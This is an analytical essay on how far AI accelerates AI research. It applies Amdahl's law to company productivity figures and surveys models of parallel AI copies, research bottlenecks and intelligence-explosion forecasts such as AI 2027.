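The history of computing offers some support for the objection. Computing power grew by many orders of magnitude, and the economy still behaved as if σ were below 1. But machines became abundant while people stayed scarce. The formula treats σ as constant, so it makes no difference which input is scarce. In practice, σ may vary. A laboratory might replace many experiments with careful thought at first, then run out of questions that thought alone can answer. σ would then start above 1 and fall below it as AI labor grew, so progress could speed up a great deal before the shortage of chips began to limit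 it.

Benjamin Jones suggests measuring σ experimentally by choosing a research goal, listing the tasks it requires, varying the effort put into each, and seeing how the result changes. An AI laboratory could do this by giving similar teams of AI researchers different numbers of chips and copies. If teams with ten times as many copies but the same number of chips made little extra progress, that would be much better evidence for the objection than 27 observations of companies that employed only people.

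## How much of AI research does AI leave at its old speed?

Nobody has directly measured what share of AI research time, before AI was used, went to steps that AI doesn't speed up. That share sets the maximum overall speedup. AI companies have published figures on how much of their code AI writes, how much of their research it leads and how much faster their staff think they work. These figures leave little doubt that AI has sped up parts of the work, but they don't show how much of the original time the other parts took.

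### What a direct measurement would need

Calculating the unaccelerated fraction requires a list of the activities that make up AI research, the share of time each took before AI, and the speedup of each since then. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, offers a first version of the list. It covers more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). The post doesn't estimate how long researchers spend on each task, and Epoch AI notes that someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each one.

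The table below uses the six categories with invented numbers, for a project that took 100 days before AI.

| Activity | Days before AI | Speedup | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Designing | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Building code and datasets | 35 | 7 | 5 |
| Running training and tests | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Analysing results | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Communicating | 10 | 2 | 5 |
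| Whole project | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |

The average speedup, weighted by how long each activity used to take, is about 3.7 times. The whole project is only 2.2 times faster, because the activities that sped up least now take up a larger share of the time.

Only deciding stays at its old speed. It took 10 percent of the time before AI, so the overall speedup can't exceed 10 times. Deciding now takes 10 days out of 45, or 22 percent, and someone who mistook that for the old share would put the limit at 4.5 times. Companies that have used AI for years could easily make this mistake, since they may have no good record of how people spent their time before.

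### Work that Claude writes or leads

Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale and internal records such as Slack messages to build an index of its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

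Epoch AI's scale describes who does the work, not how long it takes, so the remaining 10 percent or so isn't a measure of the unaccelerated fraction. A person can collaborate closely with an AI system and finish no sooner, and level 2, which is below collaboration, already includes tasks that AI speeds up meaningfully.

Suppose the percentages were shares of the time the work took before AI. If Claude made the 26 percent instantaneous and left everything else at its old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it made 90 percent instantaneous, which is also compatible with the index, research would go 10 times as fast.

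Figures on code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures imply that code not attributed to Claude had grown too, to as much as 1.6 times the 2024 total. People probably weren't typing more than before. Anthropic explained that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes automatically generated files.

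The company called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. An engineer who no longer types code still has to decide what it should do and check it.

### Faster staff and faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude extra work people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because research by METR shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

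METR puts self-reported gains in its own research at around twofold and advises great caution about both figures. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Even if the fourfold figure for staff is accurate, AI progress is not necessarily four times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Amdahl's formula allows both findings if staff work took up less than two-thirds of the original time. Waiting for training runs and experiments could account for the rest. In that case, the overall speedup would stay below threefold however fast staff work became.

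This calculation depends heavily on the poll. If staff were 2.5 times as fast, the same reasoning allows a ceiling of up to 6. If they were only twice as fast, it implies nothing about waiting, because staff work could then have been the whole job. The poll and the system card also cover different models and months. METR points out that measures of AI progress lag behind changes in research, because a gain becomes visible only when a finished model has it.

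Individual gains can also be lost when the next team can't keep up. Suppose a company's engineers write 10 changes a day, its reviewers can check 15, and its test machines can handle 30, with all three working at the same time. If AI quadruples the writing to 40 changes a day, only 15 get through, so the company's throughput rises by half even though most of the engineers could truthfully report a fourfold gain. Automating the reviews would then double throughput to 30, the most the test machines can handle.

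Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, whose essay cites Amdahl's law to explain the bottleneck in human code review. It also describes a similar problem outside engineering, where employees using capable models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

### What still needs a person

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and the figures leave out those with uncertain outcomes.

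The number of interventions doesn't measure how much human time they take. On a task that would take a person six hours, an agent that needs ten minutes of correction saves almost all of that time, while one that needs three hours saves only half. Failed tasks also take human time, which a count of successful tasks leaves out.

OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. If agents got as much done in an hour as people do, the total supply of labor would be about four times what the staff could provide alone. There is no reason to expect the two to be equal, since agents can be much faster than people at some tasks and can spend hours on failed attempts.

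The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's supply of chips had also grown a lot since 2025, so more experiments would probably have run even without agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This may mean people still do most of the planning, but a word count would understate planning anyway, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

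Anthropic tested Claude's judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier.

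Those moments favour Claude, because Anthropic selected them knowing that the person had chosen poorly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who could tell the two kinds of moment apart in advance would gain a lot from asking Claude, but making that judgement is itself difficult.

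In one Anthropic project, people contributed very little time. They chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of Claude agents designed all the experiments. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing.

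The unaccelerated fraction of that project may have been tiny. But the scoring rules let the agents find out quickly whether an idea had worked, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Research on those models needs larger experiments, and agents have to wait for them to finish.

METR tested whether agents could, without help, improve results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public training contest that people have already worked on for a long time. METR interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,400. It then had agents try to improve a March 2026 record in six runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements and were better value than people on budgets of up to about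 $3,000. METR estimated that people would have achieved more on larger budgets.

METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them. If so, agents speed up the easy part of the search and leave the rest to people at roughly the old pace, though agents' help might still speed them up.

Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so free AI labor would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10 to 30 percent. METR thought its setup encouraged the agents to run too many experiments, so a better setup would presumably lower the experiments' share of the cost.

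### Working backwards from code and releases

Software development outside AI laboratories provides another kind of evidence, because researchers can compare the amount of coding with the number of finished products. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that AI tools were associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

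If these last two figures were speedups of a single job, Amdahl's law would give the share of the job that used to be coding. Call that share p, the speedup of coding k and the overall speedup S. Rearranging the general form of the law gives

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/k)

A 180 percent rise gives k = 2.8, and a 30 percent rise gives S = 1.3. The formula then gives a coding share of 0.231/0.643, or about 36 percent. The other 64 percent is the unaccelerated fraction, so even instant coding could make the whole job only about 1.6 times as fast.

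The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Speedup of coding | Overall speedup | Implied coding share | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 2.09 | 1.3 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 69% | 3.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 52% | 2.1 |

The second row uses the pull request figure from He and colleagues, and the last two rows are hypothetical. The third row matters because 180 percent is the top of the reported range. If the typical team behind the 30 percent rise in releases had sped up its coding by much less than that, coding would have been a larger share of the work and the ceiling would be higher.

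None of these ceilings is a real estimate, even for ordinary software. Coding activity is a count of what people do, and AI may lead them to make more changes that are each worth less. Releases also vary in size, so if each one now contains more features, output has risen by more than 30 percent. Some teams may also have spent the time they saved on projects they have not released yet.

The calculation also assumes that extra code can't make up for a shortage of anything else. Benjamin Jones derives a formula that allows partial substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same two figures imply a coding share of 31 percent and a ceiling of 2.1 under that formula. Unlike most software work, AI research also needs large experiments, which may take up much of the time and which faster coding does not shorten.

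### Why the fraction moves

Laboratories try to remove the bottlenecks they find, as Anthropic did with its automated code reviewer. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The rest would still have reached users, so the company still needs its other checks, but people can spend less time on the faults the reviewer catches.

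Some delays disappear without anyone planning it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got better at this kind of problem, and one team stopped its sessions. A researcher who used to wait until the afternoon for a colleague's answer can now carry on working. A list of tasks timed in 2024 might not have included that wait.

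Laboratories can also redirect resources within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. In the following week, the chip allocation for one type of training on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. Researchers had found other uses for most of the chips, though the other experiments may have been less valuable.

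The mix of work changes as well, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so Anthropic did not save four years. It gained a more reliable system, which is probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

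Extra work of this kind makes AI's share of the total a poor measure of acceleration. Suppose a team does 100 days of work, and AI adds the equivalent of another 100 days of cleanup that the team would never have done. AI now does half the work, but the original 100 days take as long as before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to using either AI's share of the work or the speedup of the current work as a measure, because both ignore how AI changes what a company chooses to do.

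### Faster people or more people

The commenter prefers two other measures, serial and parallel labor acceleration. Both compare a company that uses AI with an imaginary one that makes the same progress without it. Serial labor acceleration is how many times as fast the imaginary company's staff would have to work. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times as many staff it would need if everyone worked at normal speed.

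A company may need a much larger increase in headcount than in staff speed to get the same gain. Suppose that 40 percent of the staff's work consists of steps that people can't divide among themselves, and that no time is spent waiting for chips. Staff who worked twice as fast would finish in half the time, but the company would need six times as many people to do the same by hiring. Hiring could never make the company more than 2.5 times as fast, though faster staff could easily exceed that limit.

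| Same progress as | Serial labor acceleration | Parallel labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Staff twice as fast | 2 | 6 |
| Staff 2.4 times as fast | 2.4 | 36 |
| Staff 2.5 times as fast or more | 2.5 or more | no number is enough |

An answer of "four times" in a staff survey is therefore hard to interpret unless the question specifies the comparison. In this example, four times as many people would do the work only 1.8 times as fast.

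These measures compare progress, so they avoid counting work that nobody needed. But nobody can observe the imaginary company, so its progress still has to be estimated. The commenter also points out that its staff would do different work from people with AI. Even very fast people would write less code and put more effort into other things, because writing code by hand would still be more work for them than for an AI system.

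### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a long series of small decisions. A fixed share of them are novel, meaning that the agent doesn't know enough to reliably predict which choice the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also check the agent's output, fix its errors and break the task into pieces. Liang assumes that the time each of these activities takes grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

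A task with twice as many decisions therefore needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but as long as some remains, the total still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang compares the share of novel decisions to the serial fraction in Amdahl's law.

Liang then simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions using the model's own assumptions, with no people or AI agents involved. Specifying one novel decision takes a person one unit of effort, and fixing an error takes two. The ordinary agent gets 95 percent of routine decisions and 30 percent of novel ones right. The better agent gets 99 percent and 70 percent right, and catches 80 percent of its own errors.

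| Novel decisions | Agent | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 0.38 |
| 30% | Ordinary | 0.84 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 1.99 |
| 30% | Better | 0.36 |

With 30 percent novel decisions, the better agent cuts human effort by more than half, to an average of 0.36 units per decision. Specifying the novel decisions takes 0.30 of that, which no improvement in the agent's accuracy can reduce. If a person working alone would also need one unit per decision, the ordinary agent would make that person 1.2 times as productive and the better one 2.8 times. Greater accuracy could raise this to at most 3.3 times. With 80 percent novel decisions, the ordinary agent would take more effort to use than it saved.

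Liang acknowledges that the simulations can't confirm the model, because they only work out the consequences of its assumptions. Effort that grows in proportion to the task also doesn't imply a low ceiling on the speedup. A person working alone also needs twice the effort for twice the task, so the speedup depends on the effort per decision, which can fall a long way. In a related calculation, Liang has a person check the agent's work whenever the chance that it is still on track would drop below 80 percent. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right needs a check every 22 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right needs a check every 223.

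The novel decisions belong to the unaccelerated fraction. Liang calls them a serial component, but several people can specify different decisions at the same time. In Liang's own model of organisations, a larger team finishes sooner, although total human effort still grows in proportion to the task.

The assumption about checking looks too strong for some work. Liang accepts that automatic tests or formal proofs could remove most of the checking where the right answer is clear. Anthropic's safety monitoring limits human checking in another way. According to Mint, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. It is much less clear whether people could judge research results from so small a sample, since a mistaken conclusion may look ordinary.

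Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task. Explaining one decision to an agent may settle many later ones, just as a new colleague needs fewer instructions after a month. If the first decision were certain to be novel and the chance of novelty then fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions made, a task with 1,000 decisions would need only about 7.5 instructions from a person, and one with a million would need about 14.

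## How do models of an intelligence explosion count parallel copies?

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that extra researchers always speed up research, though each one adds less than the last. Amdahl's law instead implies a maximum speedup, however many researchers are added. The difference hardly matters when a company hires a few hundred more people, but it could matter a great deal if better software lets the company run thousands of times as many AI researchers on the same chips.

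### A penalty without a ceiling

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, here AI software, and R is the research effort. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and δ is a constant that sets the units. λ is the parallelization penalty, the exponent that determines how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. A hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

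The table compares this power law with Amdahl's formula for a serial fraction of 1 percent.

| Researchers, relative to one | Pace with λ = 0.3 | Pace with λ = 0.5 | Speedup under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 100 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 501 | about 32,000 | 100 |

When λ is 0.5, the power law gives the lower estimate of the two for teams of up to about 10,000 and a far higher one for a team of a billion. So a λ estimated from ordinary research teams could be quite accurate for those teams and still be badly wrong for a million copies.

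Recent models use different values. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set λ at 0.6. Their simulations allow values equivalent to roughly 0.3 to 1.2 if labor accounts for half of software progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a similar exponent to the computing power used for research and sets it at 0.5, so quadrupling that computing power doubles the pace.

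At the other extreme, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, as the futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* That is an exponent of about 1.4, at which a hundred times the labor would make software improve about 570 times as fast.

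Historical growth rates can't determine λ. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 20 percent a year and software improves at a steady 28 percent a year. The extra effort must then just offset the extra difficulty, so λ × 20 ≈ β × 28. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 fits these figures, but so does a λ of 1 with a β of 0.71. The two pairs would predict different rates of improvement only if the number of researchers changed suddenly. Doubling the staff overnight would raise the pace by about 50 percent in the first case and by 100 percent in the second.

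A penalty estimated from human researchers may not apply to AI copies. When a field expands quickly, it may have to hire less able researchers, which makes the penalty look larger. Copies of one model don't get worse as their number grows, but they tend to share blind spots. The penalty may also increase with the size of the workforce, as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* notes in a thought experiment about companies with more and fewer researchers. In that case, using the harm from losing researchers to estimate the benefit of adding them would overstate the benefit.

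### When does progress feed on itself?

Historical growth does reveal the ratio of λ to β, which in the example is 28/20, or 1.4. This ratio, called r or the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. If AI does all the research, better software means more research labor, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, each AI needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many AIs. In one version of the model, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other, one and a half times as many.

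| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first version, r is about 0.63 and progress keeps slowing. In the second, r is about 1.7, and the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

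The toy model has no parallelization penalty, since twice as many AIs write twice as many papers. Davidson and Houlden include one in their formula for how the doubling time changes:

new doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is λ multiplied by the share of software progress that comes from research labor rather than from computing power for experiments. In the model, that share is a half, so a λ of 0.6 gives a p of 0.3. Similarly, r becomes λ times the share, divided by β.

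| r | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 1 | Each doubling compared with the last, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9% longer |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 13% shorter |

For a given r, the penalty determines how quickly progress accelerates or slows down, but not which of the two happens. If the first doubling takes a month and r stays at 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine months when p is 1 and after about 29 months when p is 0.3. A large penalty therefore delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it, because under the power law a growing number of copies can make up for the penalty.

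### Is r above 1?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced methods for estimating r. Eth and Davidson put most weight on its estimate for image recognition, which has a median of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for less closely related software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures suggest that r is above 1, though they use the number of researchers as a rough measure of research effort. The image recognition estimate also covers the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of copies a company can run depends on the efficiency of running one.

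Davidson and Houlden started from the same 1.4 and adjusted it for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after training bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
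| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements have become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The conclusion depends on several steps that are educated guesses. Without the doubling for more capable AI, the same calculation gives 0.6, and progress tapers off. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

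Davidson and Houlden also estimated how much the pace would jump when AI takes over research. They imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The parallelization penalty cuts the gain from having 30 times as many researchers to a factor of 7.7, and the fixed supply of computing power cuts it further to 2.8. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5, because the parallelization penalty doesn't apply to speed. Multiplying the two gives a speedup of about 15, but Davidson and Houlden cautiously used a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

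In 57 percent of their simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years' worth did. They trust these results to one significant figure at most.

Other analysts think the feedback loop is much weaker. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's progress would be self-sustaining if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from two years of AI progress suggests that the actual gain from each upgrade is smaller, though probably growing. Naam tentatively estimates that the loop is five to ten times weaker than it needs to be.

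### Tasks that AI can't do yet

The toy model assumes AI already does every research task. If some tasks still need people, those tasks could hold back the rest, and even an r above 1 may not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, claim that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

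The condition on automation makes sense when tasks can partly replace each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples the most that research can produce. This limit may never hold progress back if the share keeps halving, but it stops rising if automation stalls at 95 percent of tasks. Fast automation removes only this bottleneck, though, because an automated task still can't start until the tasks it depends on are finished.

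Tadepalli's model also includes tasks that only people can do, and it separates the quality of AI researchers from their number, so adding copies of an AI doesn't help with a task it can't do. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

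He therefore replaces r with two numbers, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles for each doubling of the research done so far. He estimates 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles over the same amount of research. He estimates 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

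An intelligence explosion happened in 49 percent of his simulations. The result depended mainly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

λ enters both of Tadepalli's numbers. A lower λ would reduce them if everything else stayed the same, but he estimates each number as a whole from past growth, so he doesn't need a separate value for λ. His model shares the standard assumption that research can absorb any amount of labor at once.

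### Trammell's ceiling

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this assumption is wrong. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

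The standard equation implies that a large enough team of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose the existing engineers would need a year. A year contains about 53,000 ten-minute periods, so if λ, the exponent on labor, is 0.5, a team 2.8 billion times as large would finish in ten minutes. This error has been harmless because no factory will ever hire that many engineers, but an AI company might increase its research workforce by many orders of magnitude.

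Trammell proposes that effective research effort is set by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers and equipment or the capacity to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls this capacity "parallelization technology." It sets the parallelization ceiling, which is the most research effort that can be used at once with the tools available. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the factory's ceiling, because engineers could then test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents does something similar for AI research.

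The ceiling rises as technology improves, so it doesn't impose a permanent limit on progress. Its effect depends on how fast it rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
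- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Suppose the ceiling on research labor doubles k times for each doubling of software. In the equation that Davidson and Houlden use, progress at the ceiling then keeps accelerating only if k is greater than 1/r. The ceiling has to rise by more than 78 percent each time software doubles if r is 1.2, and by more than 26 percent if r is 3. A ceiling is therefore most likely to prevent an explosion when r is only slightly above 1, as it is in their median estimate.

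This is also why past growth rates no longer settle whether progress will explode. Trammell thinks that past research usually ran short of researchers before it reached the ceiling, so these rates can show that r is above 1 but provide little evidence about k. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, however, r is below 1, and progress on a fixed stock of inputs won't explode in his model either.

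Trammell sees two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. Some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, and a large population of researchers has to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. AI copies should be much better than people at avoiding duplication and sharing results, because they can exchange code and experiment records without years of training. He therefore expects the ceiling to jump when copies replace human researchers. But the jump happens only once, and a growing workforce could still reach the new ceiling.

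### How soon would a ceiling matter?

If the ceiling on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel is far above the size of the first AI workforce, it would slow progress only after large gains. A rough example based on Davidson and Houlden's median values assumes that software doubles in about 11 days when AI takes over the research, the number of AI researchers doubles with it, and software has no limit of its own. Once the number of researchers reaches a fixed ceiling, extra copies add nothing, and each further doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last because improvements get harder to find.

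| Fixed ceiling, relative to the AI workforce at the start | Time for software to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to it | 9.2 months | 61 months |
| 32 times as high | 4.0 months | 22.5 months |
| About 1,000 times as high | 3.2 months | 9.8 months |
| No ceiling | 3.2 months | 5.5 months |

At the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume, one doubling every three months, these improvements would take 30 and 60 months. So even if the first AI workforce is already at the ceiling and the ceiling never rises, the first thousandfold improvement takes about a third as long as it would at that pace. The next thousandfold improvement takes more than four years. A ceiling of this kind would rule out a runaway explosion, but society would still have to deal with very fast progress in the first year.

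The ceiling could also be lower than the size of the first AI workforce, which would reduce the initial jump. If today's tools could support only ten times as many researchers as a company has now, having 30 times as many would multiply the pace by 2.0 instead of 2.8. With the same gain from thinking speed, the total speedup would fall from about 15 to 11. This loss is small because, under the power law, going from 10 to 30 times as many researchers adds little even without a ceiling.

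All of these figures depend on the initial speedup of 8. If the actual speedup were much smaller, perhaps because experiments took as long as before, the gains in the table would come much later, whatever the ceiling.

### Progress without more copies

Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. For instance, AI systems won't leave a company to found a competitor, and some economic models suggest that this alone would help progress a great deal. Developers might also make AI teams more varied than human ones, though copies of a model currently share most of their biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

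AI systems could also develop better research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) compared their taste with that of human experts and applied the result to the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI could speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better taste alone was enough to make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 percent. This assumes that taste keeps improving at the recent rate throughout the forecast.

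Better research taste can replace many copies, but it doesn't necessarily shorten a chain of steps. In the example of five advances that must come in order, each year-long attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, so a lone researcher needs 25 years on average and unlimited copies need five. If better taste raised that chance to 50 percent, the lone researcher would need only ten years, but the copies would still need five. The copies would finish sooner only if better taste helped them find a route with fewer steps or quicker experiments.

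Naam is more pessimistic than Trammell about adding copies. He argues that when teams of agents try to solve harder problems, each doubling of the team raises their success by a constant amount at best. If research worked this way, extra copies would be of little help long before they reached a firm ceiling. In the calculation above, after 20 doublings of software, improvements are 32 times as hard to find. Under the power law, the larger workforce multiplies research output by 64, so progress is twice as fast as at the start. If each doubling of the workforce instead added only as much output as the first one did, output would be 5.6 times as high, and progress would be less than a fifth as fast as at the start.

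Naam's evidence is mostly about whether a team can solve a problem that a single agent can't. He agrees that more agents can work through many problems faster. His results may understate what copies can contribute if AI research advances mainly through many modest improvements, but they could be quite a good guide if research depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, as he expects.

Recent progress at AI companies doesn't show how much adding copies helps. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess from a METR report on Anthropic that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of a recent acceleration, but that acceleration could have come from more copies, better ones or faster ones. To isolate the effect of numbers, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for the same length of time. Repeating the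 test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on gains from adding agents rises.

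## Can running copies faster get round the limit?

Running an AI copy faster can shorten a chain of dependent steps, which adding more copies can't do. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could get through a month of dependent reasoning in a day. Speed therefore raises Amdahl's limit where the serial steps consist of thinking, but not where they consist of training runs.

People argued over this in 2025, after the scenario *AI 2027* forecast that AI would eventually make AI research thousands of times faster.

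### The multipliers in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research, with superintelligence following within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the reasoning for that speed in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long each stage would take human researchers without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimate the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the research would go with AI's help.

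| Milestone | Multiplier | Years to the next milestone, humans alone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research | 5 | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher at the whole job | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
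| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

More than a century of human research fits into about 13 months, but the 80 percent range for the last date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

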